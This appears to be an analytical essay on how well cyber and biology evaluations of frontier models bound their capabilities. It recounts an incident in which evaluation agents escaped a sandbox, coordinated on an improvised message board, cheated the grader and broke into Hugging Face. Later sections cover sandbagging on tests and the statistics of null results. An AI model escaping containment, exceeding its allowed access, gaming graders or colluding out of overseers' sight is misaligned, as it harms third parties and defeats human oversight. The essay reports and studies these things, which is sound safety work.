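Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested the model on FrontierCyber, Irregular's newest benchmark. The challenges use current phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaws, and the model gets no hint about where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Each success meant that a model had broken into a product in current use, though neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

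One of the flaws, in a widely used database, let someone with a read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting it would typically take an experienced specialist several days. The system card describes what appears to be the same flaw more mildly, as a way for read-only users to change and delete data. Another flaw let a malicious phone app read and delete other apps' files, even on phones with the latest security updates. In a third test, Sol noticed that developers had just fixed a flaw in their source code, and it had a working attack within five hours of the fix, days before the fix reached users.

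Irregular also found that Sol was weak against well-defended targets, struggled to coordinate long operations, and could not reliably carry out many kinds of attack from start to finish. Overall, it judged Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the published evidence showed that Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, but gave much less reason to think it could run a long attack by itself.

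### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was still testing Sol when it published the card. One of the evaluations, ExploitGym, tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests so that it could measure the agents' full ability. On 8 July, some of the agents got onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July, while looking for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

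In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

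The evaluation's scores would not have shown that the agents could break into a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had got it. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore added nothing to their scores.

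### How much of it was Sol's doing?

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had carried out the attack together. A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. According to the August report, this model was about the same scale as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

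The research model did most of the damage. One of its agents found the exposed login details that gave the group a way into Hugging Face, and others worked out how to get further and led the main break-in. Sol's agents played a smaller part. One ran code on another Hugging Face server by reproducing an exploit that other agents had already used, then tried and failed to get broader access. Another copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. A third used login details from the message board to read ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset.

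This is weak evidence that the system card underestimated Sol. Reproducing an exploit that another agent has already worked out is well below the Critical threshold, and arguably below what Irregular had seen Sol do alone. But the attack is a poor test of Sol's limits. Sol agents didn't need to find a way in once another agent had found one, so nobody can tell from the record whether they could have. Running a group of Sol agents without the research model would be a much better test.

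This account of who did what comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to prefer it because it was selling Sol and had no plans to sell the research model. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the weeks before it.

The critics Nolan interviewed in July did not yet have this breakdown. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought the models were Critical under a plain reading of the policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the same about "this internally deployed model". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models had met the standard.

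Their argument is fairly strong for the research model. Its agents had only a test to pass, but they planned and carried out an attack on a real company. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the Critical threshold. However, the agents got in with login details that users had left exposed, so someone could reasonably dispute how well defended the target was. Johnson also pointed out that the policy's phrase about exploits of all severity levels might require something more serious, such as taking over an operating system.

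OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework once it finished investigating. On 6 August, before OpenAI published the technical report, its *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) kept the updated version of Sol at High. OpenAI later designated its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical.

The card could also have been too reassuring because its cyber section reports no test of agents from separate runs sharing what they find. VulnLMP tested Sol on a fixed set of software, in campaigns that people supervised and redirected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from separate runs and shared their discoveries, which OpenAI says made them much more capable than any one agent would have been. Some also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and those with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. An attacker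 could deliberately let agents share discoveries in the same way, and might get more from Sol than OpenAI's tests did.

The research model raises a similar doubt. If OpenAI got this behaviour from a model of about Sol's scale by training it for persistence and teamwork, the same training might bring out more in Sol. Only OpenAI, or someone who stole Sol's weights, could train Sol this way.

### What OpenAI already knew

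Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the attack should not have been a surprise. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that the best models could find unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, Sol was far above the earlier trend. OpenAI's first statement made a similar point about AISI's results, saying the incident implied that these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

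Epoch AI published this the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when knowing the outcome made the relevant warnings easier to pick out. Epoch AI also conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict. Neither AISI nor Irregular had said that Sol could run an attack lasting several days against a large company. AISI had limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, and Irregular had doubted that Sol could coordinate long operations.

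But OpenAI could have seen that the sandbox might fail without predicting the whole attack. The sandbox gave agents access to a service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. An agent that found an unknown flaw in the service might escape the sandbox. Irregular had just shown that Sol could find unknown flaws in databases and phones, so it could probably find one in package software too.

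OpenAI also had evidence from its own systems, starting two months earlier:

- On 26 May, agents in training got onto the internet through a flaw in the package service. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access around that time.
- On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a new flaw in the service and gave themselves administrator access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to that evaluation, and they advised that there was no need to stop it.
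- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service crash. Over the next two days OpenAI took it offline, found the unauthorised access and blocked the routes it knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI largely agrees. It says some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The card had also reported that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, although it still did so rarely.

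OpenAI normally monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run those monitors on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. That result is about how the models tend to behave, so it doesn't lower the estimate of what they can do for someone who wants them to attack.

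OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a more general explanation, that models had become capable in so many areas that companies were struggling to measure them all (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This may well be true, but it doesn't explain much here, because OpenAI had measured hacking ability extensively, had printed outsiders' findings in the card, and was measuring hacking ability again when the attack happened.

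The attack therefore mostly involved abilities that testers had measured but nobody had acted on. The research model is a partial exception, because the incident occurred during testing meant to find out what it could do, and no published test had cleared it. OpenAI did rely on a test of containment, and says it had "tested and validated this sandbox" before the agents got out. A sandbox test that finds no way out can mislead, just as a model test that finds no dangerous ability can, if the testers are worse at breaking out than the agents they later put inside.

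A different judgement about Sol might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI used the card's judgement to help decide which safeguards to put on the released product, but it had switched those safeguards off for the evaluation. If OpenAI had rated Sol Critical on 9 July, its policy would have required it to halt further development, and OpenAI might have stopped the evaluations too. But the card did not cover the research model, and agents had already reached the internet by then.

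### What people got out of the models later

Later evidence bears more directly on whether the card underestimated the model. Pedhapati reports in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that the model, on its Ultra setting, built a working exploit for a recent version of Google's Chrome browser "with limited nudges". Chrome shares its underlying software with Chromium, where OpenAI's testers had failed to get a complete exploit.

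The two results can both be right. Pedhapati's exploit took over the renderer, the part of the browser that processes web pages, but a complete exploit would normally also have to escape Chrome's restrictions on the renderer. The model also had some human help and reportedly worked from flaws that public patches had already revealed, whereas the Critical threshold covers exploiting unknown flaws without human help. Pedhapati's security company, Hacktron, has a partnership with OpenAI, and its blog post is not an independent replication. The post suggests that a skilled user could get further with Sol than a reader of the card might expect, but it does not show that OpenAI classified the model wrongly.

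Abilities can also appear after further training. OpenAI later introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains, and to refuse less often. Sol had fallen short on exploit chains in VulnLMP. OpenAI presumably expected the training to work, so Sol's failure on that test can't be taken as a limit on what a specialised version could do. OpenAI offers the new model only for authorised security work, and anyone deciding how tightly to restrict it would need a separate evaluation.

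GPT-5.5's ability to find severe flaws may also have come to light late. Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and concludes that the earlier model already had the ability. Irregular built FrontierCyber because established benchmarks do not directly measure whether a model can break into current products without planted flaws or known solutions. If GPT-5.5 went on sale before Irregular ran it on FrontierCyber, people were using it before anyone had measured that ability properly. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 as High, so it had safeguards in place for a model that was good at hacking.

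| Case | Earlier result | What changed | Later result | Had anyone relied on the earlier result? | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% of tasks solved | New scaffold | 28.3% on the same model | No known decision | True miss, on a test of ordinary software work |
| Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2 | Low scores for exploiting flaws | Better tools and more attempts | Reportedly up to twenty times higher on some tests | Meta, in playing down the effect on real attacks | True miss |
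| InterCode-CTF | Many puzzles unsolved | Simple agents, more attempts and newer models | Nearly all solved, partly because of the newer models | No known decision | Partly a miss, partly better models |
| Claude and GTG-1002 | Improving results on practice tasks, with no formal threshold | Skilled operators who lied to get past refusals | Most of the hands-on work in a real campaign | No clear sign that anyone did | Safeguards bypassed, with a possible miss |
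| GPT-5.5 on FrontierCyber | Treated as High | New benchmark on real products | Severe unknown flaws found | OpenAI, though it already had High safeguards | Possible miss |
| Sol in the Hugging Face attack | High, not Critical | Filters off and help from other agents | Code run on a server and some private data copied | OpenAI, when it released Sol | Measured but not acted on |
| The research model in the same attack | No published result | Internet access and shared discoveries | Main part of the break-in | OpenAI relied on its test of the sandbox | Found during testing, when containment failed |
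| Sol and Chrome | No complete browser exploit | Ultra setting, human nudges and reportedly public patches | A renderer exploit, according to Pedhapati | OpenAI, in ruling out Critical | Possible miss, short of the Critical threshold |

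## How much does a clean result prove?

In several of these cases, a test found little and someone later got the same model to do more. Some misses of this kind are bad luck. If a model succeeds only occasionally, a short series of attempts may well include no successes, and testers can calculate how often that will happen.

### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose testers run a model on a dangerous task 30 times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Statisticians get an upper bound on *p* by setting this chance equal to 5%, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. If *p* were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one success in 30 attempts would be more than 95%.

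Testers can easily see no successes from a model that would almost certainly work for an attacker who keeps trying. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all of 30 test attempts about 40% of the time, because 0.97³⁰ is about 0.40. An attacker who tried 100 times would fail every time with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and so would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

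Tests of long tasks often have even fewer attempts. For example, Sol's ten failed attempts at AISI's "Doing Life" range give an upper bound of about 26% on its success rate. Three of those attempts nearly reached the end, so Sol could plausibly succeed sometimes.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Thirty attempts might consist of ten tries at each of three tasks, and a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten attempts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Thirty attempts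 then count as about 16 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 17%.

The attacker's 95% chance of success also assumes that the attempts are independent. An average success rate of 3% might mean that the model can always break into three targets in a hundred and never into the others. Attacking one target 100 times would then be mostly wasted effort, but attacking 100 targets once each would work well.

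Published results don't always show how often a model gives harmful responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers concerned about users needed that count more than the number of prompts, because users receive individual responses.

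### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound identifies the success rates that would make a clean result surprising, but not the probability that the model is dangerous, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Multiplying the earlier odds of danger by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

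Kaur applies this to lists of harmful requests, where each prompt is a trial and testers count harmful answers. Such lists mostly measure whether a model complies, but the arithmetic is the same for any repeated pass-or-fail test. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 prompts. A model that answers 1% of such prompts harmfully would give no harmful answers on a list that long about 0.5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would do so about 7.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.07. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after a clean result, put the probability of the higher one at about 7%.

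A clean result on the same 520 prompts proves very little about rarer harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a model with a rate of 0.05%. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would, after a clean result, still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%.

The ratio compares only the two rates the tester chose. Even the model with a 0.5% rate would rarely produce a clean result, so a sensible reader would suspect the true rate was lower than both.

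Kaur also reports that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. A single genuine success is still enough to prove that a model can do something at all.

### How many trials a clean result needs

The same ratio can tell testers how large a test to run. They choose *τ*, the likelihood ratio they want a clean result to achieve, and *r*, the acceptable harm rate as a fraction of the dangerous one. If *p* is the dangerous rate, the number of trials they need is

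*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)], which is approximately −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)] when *p* is small.

The choice of *τ* depends on how costly a mistaken release would be compared with an unnecessary delay. Kaur's figures for an acceptable rate that is half the dangerous one show how quickly the requirement grows:

| What a clean result does to the odds of danger | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
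|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer needs a test about ten times larger. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the most anyone could feasibly run. At that limit, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, or 14 harmful answers per million requests. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

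The limit of 100,000 is an assumption that suits some tests much better than others. Running 100,000 short prompts would be cheap, but the same number of long hacking runs would cost far more, and nobody could put 100,000 novices through a laboratory. Kaur doesn't claim that chemical or biological risks fall below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

### Telling dangerous models from safe ones

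A skilled red team needs far fewer trials than a fixed list of prompts to provide the same evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur uses *q*₁ for the probability that a test procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ for the same probability with an acceptable model. A clean result from *n* independent repetitions has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. A list of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to reach the same ratio.

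Even when a red team has a high success rate, its failures are weak evidence of safety if it breaks acceptable models almost as often as dangerous ones. A red team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones has to fail five times in a row before the ratio falls to 0.13. If it breaks both kinds equally often, its failures prove nothing. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real red team. Developers should therefore not rely on the attack success rate, a common measure of red-teaming, because it gives no information about *q*₀.

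In a test of ability, *q*₀ should be close to zero, because a model that lacks an ability will rarely appear to have it unless it cheats or the scoring is wrong. The ratio for one campaign is then roughly one minus the test's sensitivity. A null result therefore cuts the odds of danger to about a tenth of their previous value if the sensitivity is 90%, but only to about nine-tenths if it is 10%.

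Testers can estimate sensitivity by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability, such as one in which it was planted. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and underperforms while the reference model does not.

Evaluators can also easily exaggerate *n*. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run another, someone has to start over with a different operator or random seed.

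### Starting from the assumption of danger

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) treats a null result as a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers choose a success rate that would worry them and assume that the model reaches it. They reject that assumption only if so few successes would be unlikely at that rate. Most experiments start by assuming that there is no effect, but this one starts by assuming danger, so a very small test leaves the assumption of danger in place.

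If the worrying success rate is 1%, for example, the testers need 299 attempts without a success to reject it at the usual 5% level. To allow for one success, they need 473 attempts.

Testers can often save effort by updating the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stopping when it is low or high enough. To distinguish a 10% success rate from a 1% rate with no more than a 5% chance of error in either direction, they need 61 attempts if they fix the number beforehand, and can clear a model that succeeds at most twice. If they instead update the ratio of the 10% rate's likelihood to the 1% rate's as they go, multiplying it by about 0.91 for each failure and by ten for each success, they can clear the model after 31 attempts if all of them fail.

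Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) found savings of 20% to 30% with a related method in tests at the 5% level, so a 40% saving is plausible as a best case. Testers must set the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they can stop whenever the results look reassuring.

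Testing for more capabilities also raises the chance of missing at least one. If a model has 20 dangerous capabilities and each test independently has a 5% chance of missing the one it tests for, the chance of at least one miss is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections, Bonferroni's and the somewhat less strict one by Simes. Bonferroni's divides the 5% among the 20 tests, which raises the number of clean attempts needed for each from 299 to 597.

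*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, warns that strict statistical corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. This warning applies to studies that begin by assuming AI has no effect, where a stricter test makes it harder to report a danger. Strict corrections make sense when testers begin by assuming danger, because they then make it harder to report safety.

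Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and concluded that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support a null result at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The abstract doesn't name those evaluations. As an illustration, ten clean attempts, like Sol's at "Doing Life", are too few to support a claim that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, which would take 59.

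### A null result from a biology laboratory

Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is that AI could help people without training. The laboratory trial that CSIS described tested how much it helps them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave the 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, eight weeks to work through a series of tasks without instruction. Together the tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

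The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

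Those figures are the trial's sensitivity, so they yield likelihood ratios. The trial would find no significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference, a ratio of about 0.67. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against a doubling. It is considerably stronger evidence against a tripling, for which the ratio is about 0.28.

Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. But other results also suggest that AI helped. At 21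 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who got through was larger in the AI group, and 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than tripled novices' success at work like this, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers who want to claim safety use an equivalence test, in which they set the largest acceptable effect in advance and check whether the data exclude anything larger. The trial's main result would pass if that limit were a tripling of the completion rate, but not if it were a doubling.

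The same paper asks for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. By a standard approximation, a 95% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

The novices also did their own elicitation, after four hours of training in how to use AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than AISI previously allowed for a single hacking task. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and the participants didn't always know enough to notice. More use might not have helped, since people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells, though that comparison was imprecise too.

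Novices are the right people to elicit a model's capabilities if the threat is an amateur alone with a chatbot. They are less suitable if an expert might build a tool for the amateur, or if the amateur has more time to practise. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, and developers have since released much stronger models. In other ways the trial was easier than real life, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and simplified the DNA assembly.

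### More trials of a weak test

A larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but it would still have measured only what novices could do with those models after four hours of training. The same limit applies to every calculation here. Kaur points out that a success rate depends on the model, the elicitation and the scoring rule, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

Suppose a tester runs a model on AISI's "The Last Ones" range 1,000 times with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, well below the 30 million that any model needs. Every run fails, so the tester can report an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. The statistics are correct, but Claude Mythos Preview completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens. The tester could have used the same total number of tokens for 100 runs at that higher limit.

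*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. A statistical upper bound doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the success rate in the setup tested, and an attacker may have a better setup.

The choice of tasks similarly limits what a clean result can prove. Kaur compared two lists of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots, and found that the prompts on the lists were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Testers would learn little about other kinds of prompts by adding more of the same kind. Most of the real messages were ordinary requests, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the lists resemble real attacks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when testers can generalize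 from a few tasks to a whole family of them. Their results relate the number of tests needed to a measure of how much the test environments differ.

Testers can include their doubts about elicitation in the calculation. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that their setup works and a 10% chance that it would never get a success from any model. If it works, a dangerous model would succeed in 10% of attempts. If a harmless model always fails, the likelihood ratio after *n* clean attempts is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.14 after 30 attempts and 0.10 after 100, and more attempts will hardly lower it. Testers who began at even odds would still think the model had about a 9% chance of being dangerous, and only better evidence that their elicitation works could reduce that.

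## When is an imperfect test worse than no test?

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as long as one person makes the decision and updates their beliefs correctly. This applies even to a clean result from a doubtful test, which is still some evidence of safety. Anyone who claims that a poor test is worse than none therefore has to explain which of the theorem's conditions fails.

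### Good's theorem

Suppose someone has to choose an action, and the value *U*(*a*) of each action *a* depends on facts they don't know. Without a test, the best they can do is pick the action with the highest expected value. If they see a test result first, they can pick the best action for whichever result comes up. It takes three steps to prove that this is at least as good:

1. Let *b* be the action they would have chosen without the test. For every possible result *x*, the best available action is at least as good as *b*, so maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *x*] ≥ E[*U*(*b*) | *x*].
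2. Average both sides over all the results, weighting each by its probability. The right side becomes E[*U*(*b*)], because a person's expectations after the test must average out to their expectation before it.
3. The left side is now the expected value of testing first and then choosing. It is at least E[*U*(*b*)], the expected value of choosing without the test.

People who can ignore a result lose nothing by seeing it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson both anticipated this argument decades before Good. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that is itself uncertain. So a developer's doubt about whether the testers scored the result properly is not enough, alone, to make the theorem inapplicable.

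Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof assumes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the main conditions. The decision-maker's choices must not change the probabilities of the facts they are uncertain about, and they must later act as they now plan to. The theorem also measures expected value by the decision-maker's own probabilities. If those are badly wrong, a test can look valuable to the decision-maker and make things worse.

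### Trusting a test too much

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has a new model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model brings a gain of 5, but also causes a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. Releasing it untested therefore has an expected value of 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5. Holding it back is worth 0, so a developer that cared about everyone's losses would hold it back.

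Now suppose the developer can run a free test that never raises a false alarm, and believes that the test detects 90% of dangerous models. If the model passes, the developer would put the probability of danger at 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. Release is worthwhile whenever that probability is below 5%, so the developer releases the model if it passes and holds it otherwise. The developer expects this plan to be worth 3.55.

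But the test actually detects only 40% of dangerous models. Out of 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, 96 pass, including six dangerous ones. Releasing the models that pass has an expected value of 0.96 × 5 − 0.06 × 100 = −1.2 per model tested, which is worse than holding every model without testing.

If *s* is the test's true sensitivity, the value of releasing after a null result is −5 + 9.5*s*. This is zero when *s* is about 53%, so the test makes things worse if its sensitivity is below that and the developer trusts it anyway.

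The developer would have avoided the loss if it had known the test's true sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 40%, the probability of danger after a null result is 6.25%, still above the 5% threshold, so the developer would hold the model whatever the result. The test would have no value, but it would do no harm. Moderate doubt about the sensitivity wouldn't be enough to prevent the loss, because a developer that thought 40% and 90% equally likely would still release the model after a null result.

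Some evidence suggests that real developers overrate their tests. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench when Anthropic tested it, but METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so changing the tester affected the score far more than changing the model did. Stein-Perlman says his examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

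Redwood Research reached a similar view in 2026 about alignment assessments, which test whether a model has harmful aims or would act on them. It considers these assessments less reliable than developers claim. It thinks the tests of whether a model can misbehave covertly are weak, because models probably recognise them and may underperform, deliberately or otherwise. This is a judgement rather than a measurement of sensitivity. Sensitivity figures would settle the matter, but Kaur found that developers almost never publish them.

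### What would have happened without the test

The same test does good if the developer would otherwise have released the model untested. Releasing without testing is worth −5, and releasing only after a null result is worth −1.2, so the test adds 3.8. All of that gain comes from holding back the four models in every 100 that are dangerous and fail the test, which avoids a net loss of 95 for each one. The developer's false belief about the test's sensitivity does no harm here, because the developer would have released the models that passed even without the test.

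A developer can also release models with safeguards. Suppose the safeguards lower the benefit of release by 1 and cut the harm from a dangerous model by 80%. Releasing every model untested but with safeguards is then worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the developer starts testing, holds models that fail, and drops the safeguards from those that pass, the value falls to −1.2. If it keeps the safeguards on models that pass, the value rises to 2.64.

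| What the developer would do without a test | Value | What it does after a null | Value with the test | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model | 0 | Releases it, trusting the test | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Hold the model | 0 | Holds it, knowing the test is poor | 0 | 0 |
| Release it | −5 | Releases it | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| Release it with safeguards | +2 | Drops the safeguards | −1.2 | −3.2 |
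| Release it with safeguards | +2 | Keeps the safeguards | +2.64 | +0.64 |

The test has a sensitivity of 40% in every row, and the developer always withholds a model that fails. Whether the test helps or harms depends on what the developer would have done without it and what the developer does after a pass. What real companies would do without a test is a separate, factual question.

Even a careful developer could drop the safeguards after a null result. If it believes the test detects 90% of dangerous models, it calculates that dropping them is worth 3.55 and keeping them is worth 3.44. The break-even sensitivity is about 89%, so a small overestimate can change the decision. The sensitivity would have to be about 74% for testing and dropping safeguards after a null result to match never testing and always keeping them.

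### Do people take more risk after a pass?

There is little evidence on whether an imperfect test is worse than no test. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gave some AI developers a null result, gave others no result, and compared what they released. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had validated the sandbox and ran the evaluations without its usual monitors, so the validation may have made it less cautious. But OpenAI hasn't said that it ran without the monitors because of the validation, and it might have taken the same risk without testing the sandbox.

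Medicine has better-controlled evidence about individuals. *Effects of HIV Counseling and Testing on Sexual Risk Behavior* (Weinhardt et al., 1999) combined 27 studies and found that people who tested negative did not change their behaviour any more than people who had not taken a test. This is evidence against a general tendency to take more risks after a reassuring result. However, the tests came with counselling meant to discourage risk, and the people tested had their own health to protect. An AI company, by contrast, may save money by dropping a safeguard, while other people bear much of the harm if the test was wrong.

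### When the people deciding don't bear the whole loss

Good's theorem concerns one person's expected value, so it doesn't rule out harm to others. Suppose the developer in the example receives the whole gain of 5 but would bear only 60 of the loss of 100. It would still hold back an untested model, since its expected value from release is 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1. Now suppose it has the 40% test and knows exactly how poor the test is.

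After a null result, the probability of danger is 6.25%, and release is worth 5 − 0.0625 × 60 = +1.25 to the developer, so it releases models that pass. Averaged over all models, the test leaves the developer 1.2 better off and everyone else 2.4 worse off. This happens even though nobody has misjudged the test, and the developer's gain is what the theorem predicts for the party that runs it.

If the developer bore only 10 of the loss, it would release untested models too. The test would then help the public, because the developer would hold back the models that failed. A weak test is therefore most harmful when a developer is cautious enough to hold back an untested model but would release one that passed the test. It could do the same harm if a regulator or an important customer would object to an untested release but accept a null result.

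A test can also do harm if people have to act on the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers decision-makers who work with a range of probabilities and judge each choice by its lowest expected value. It proves that free information can hurt them only if they must act on it. In the example, a company policy might require release after a pass, perhaps because executives had promised it to investors. Even if everyone involved knew that the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, the overall result would still be −1.2.

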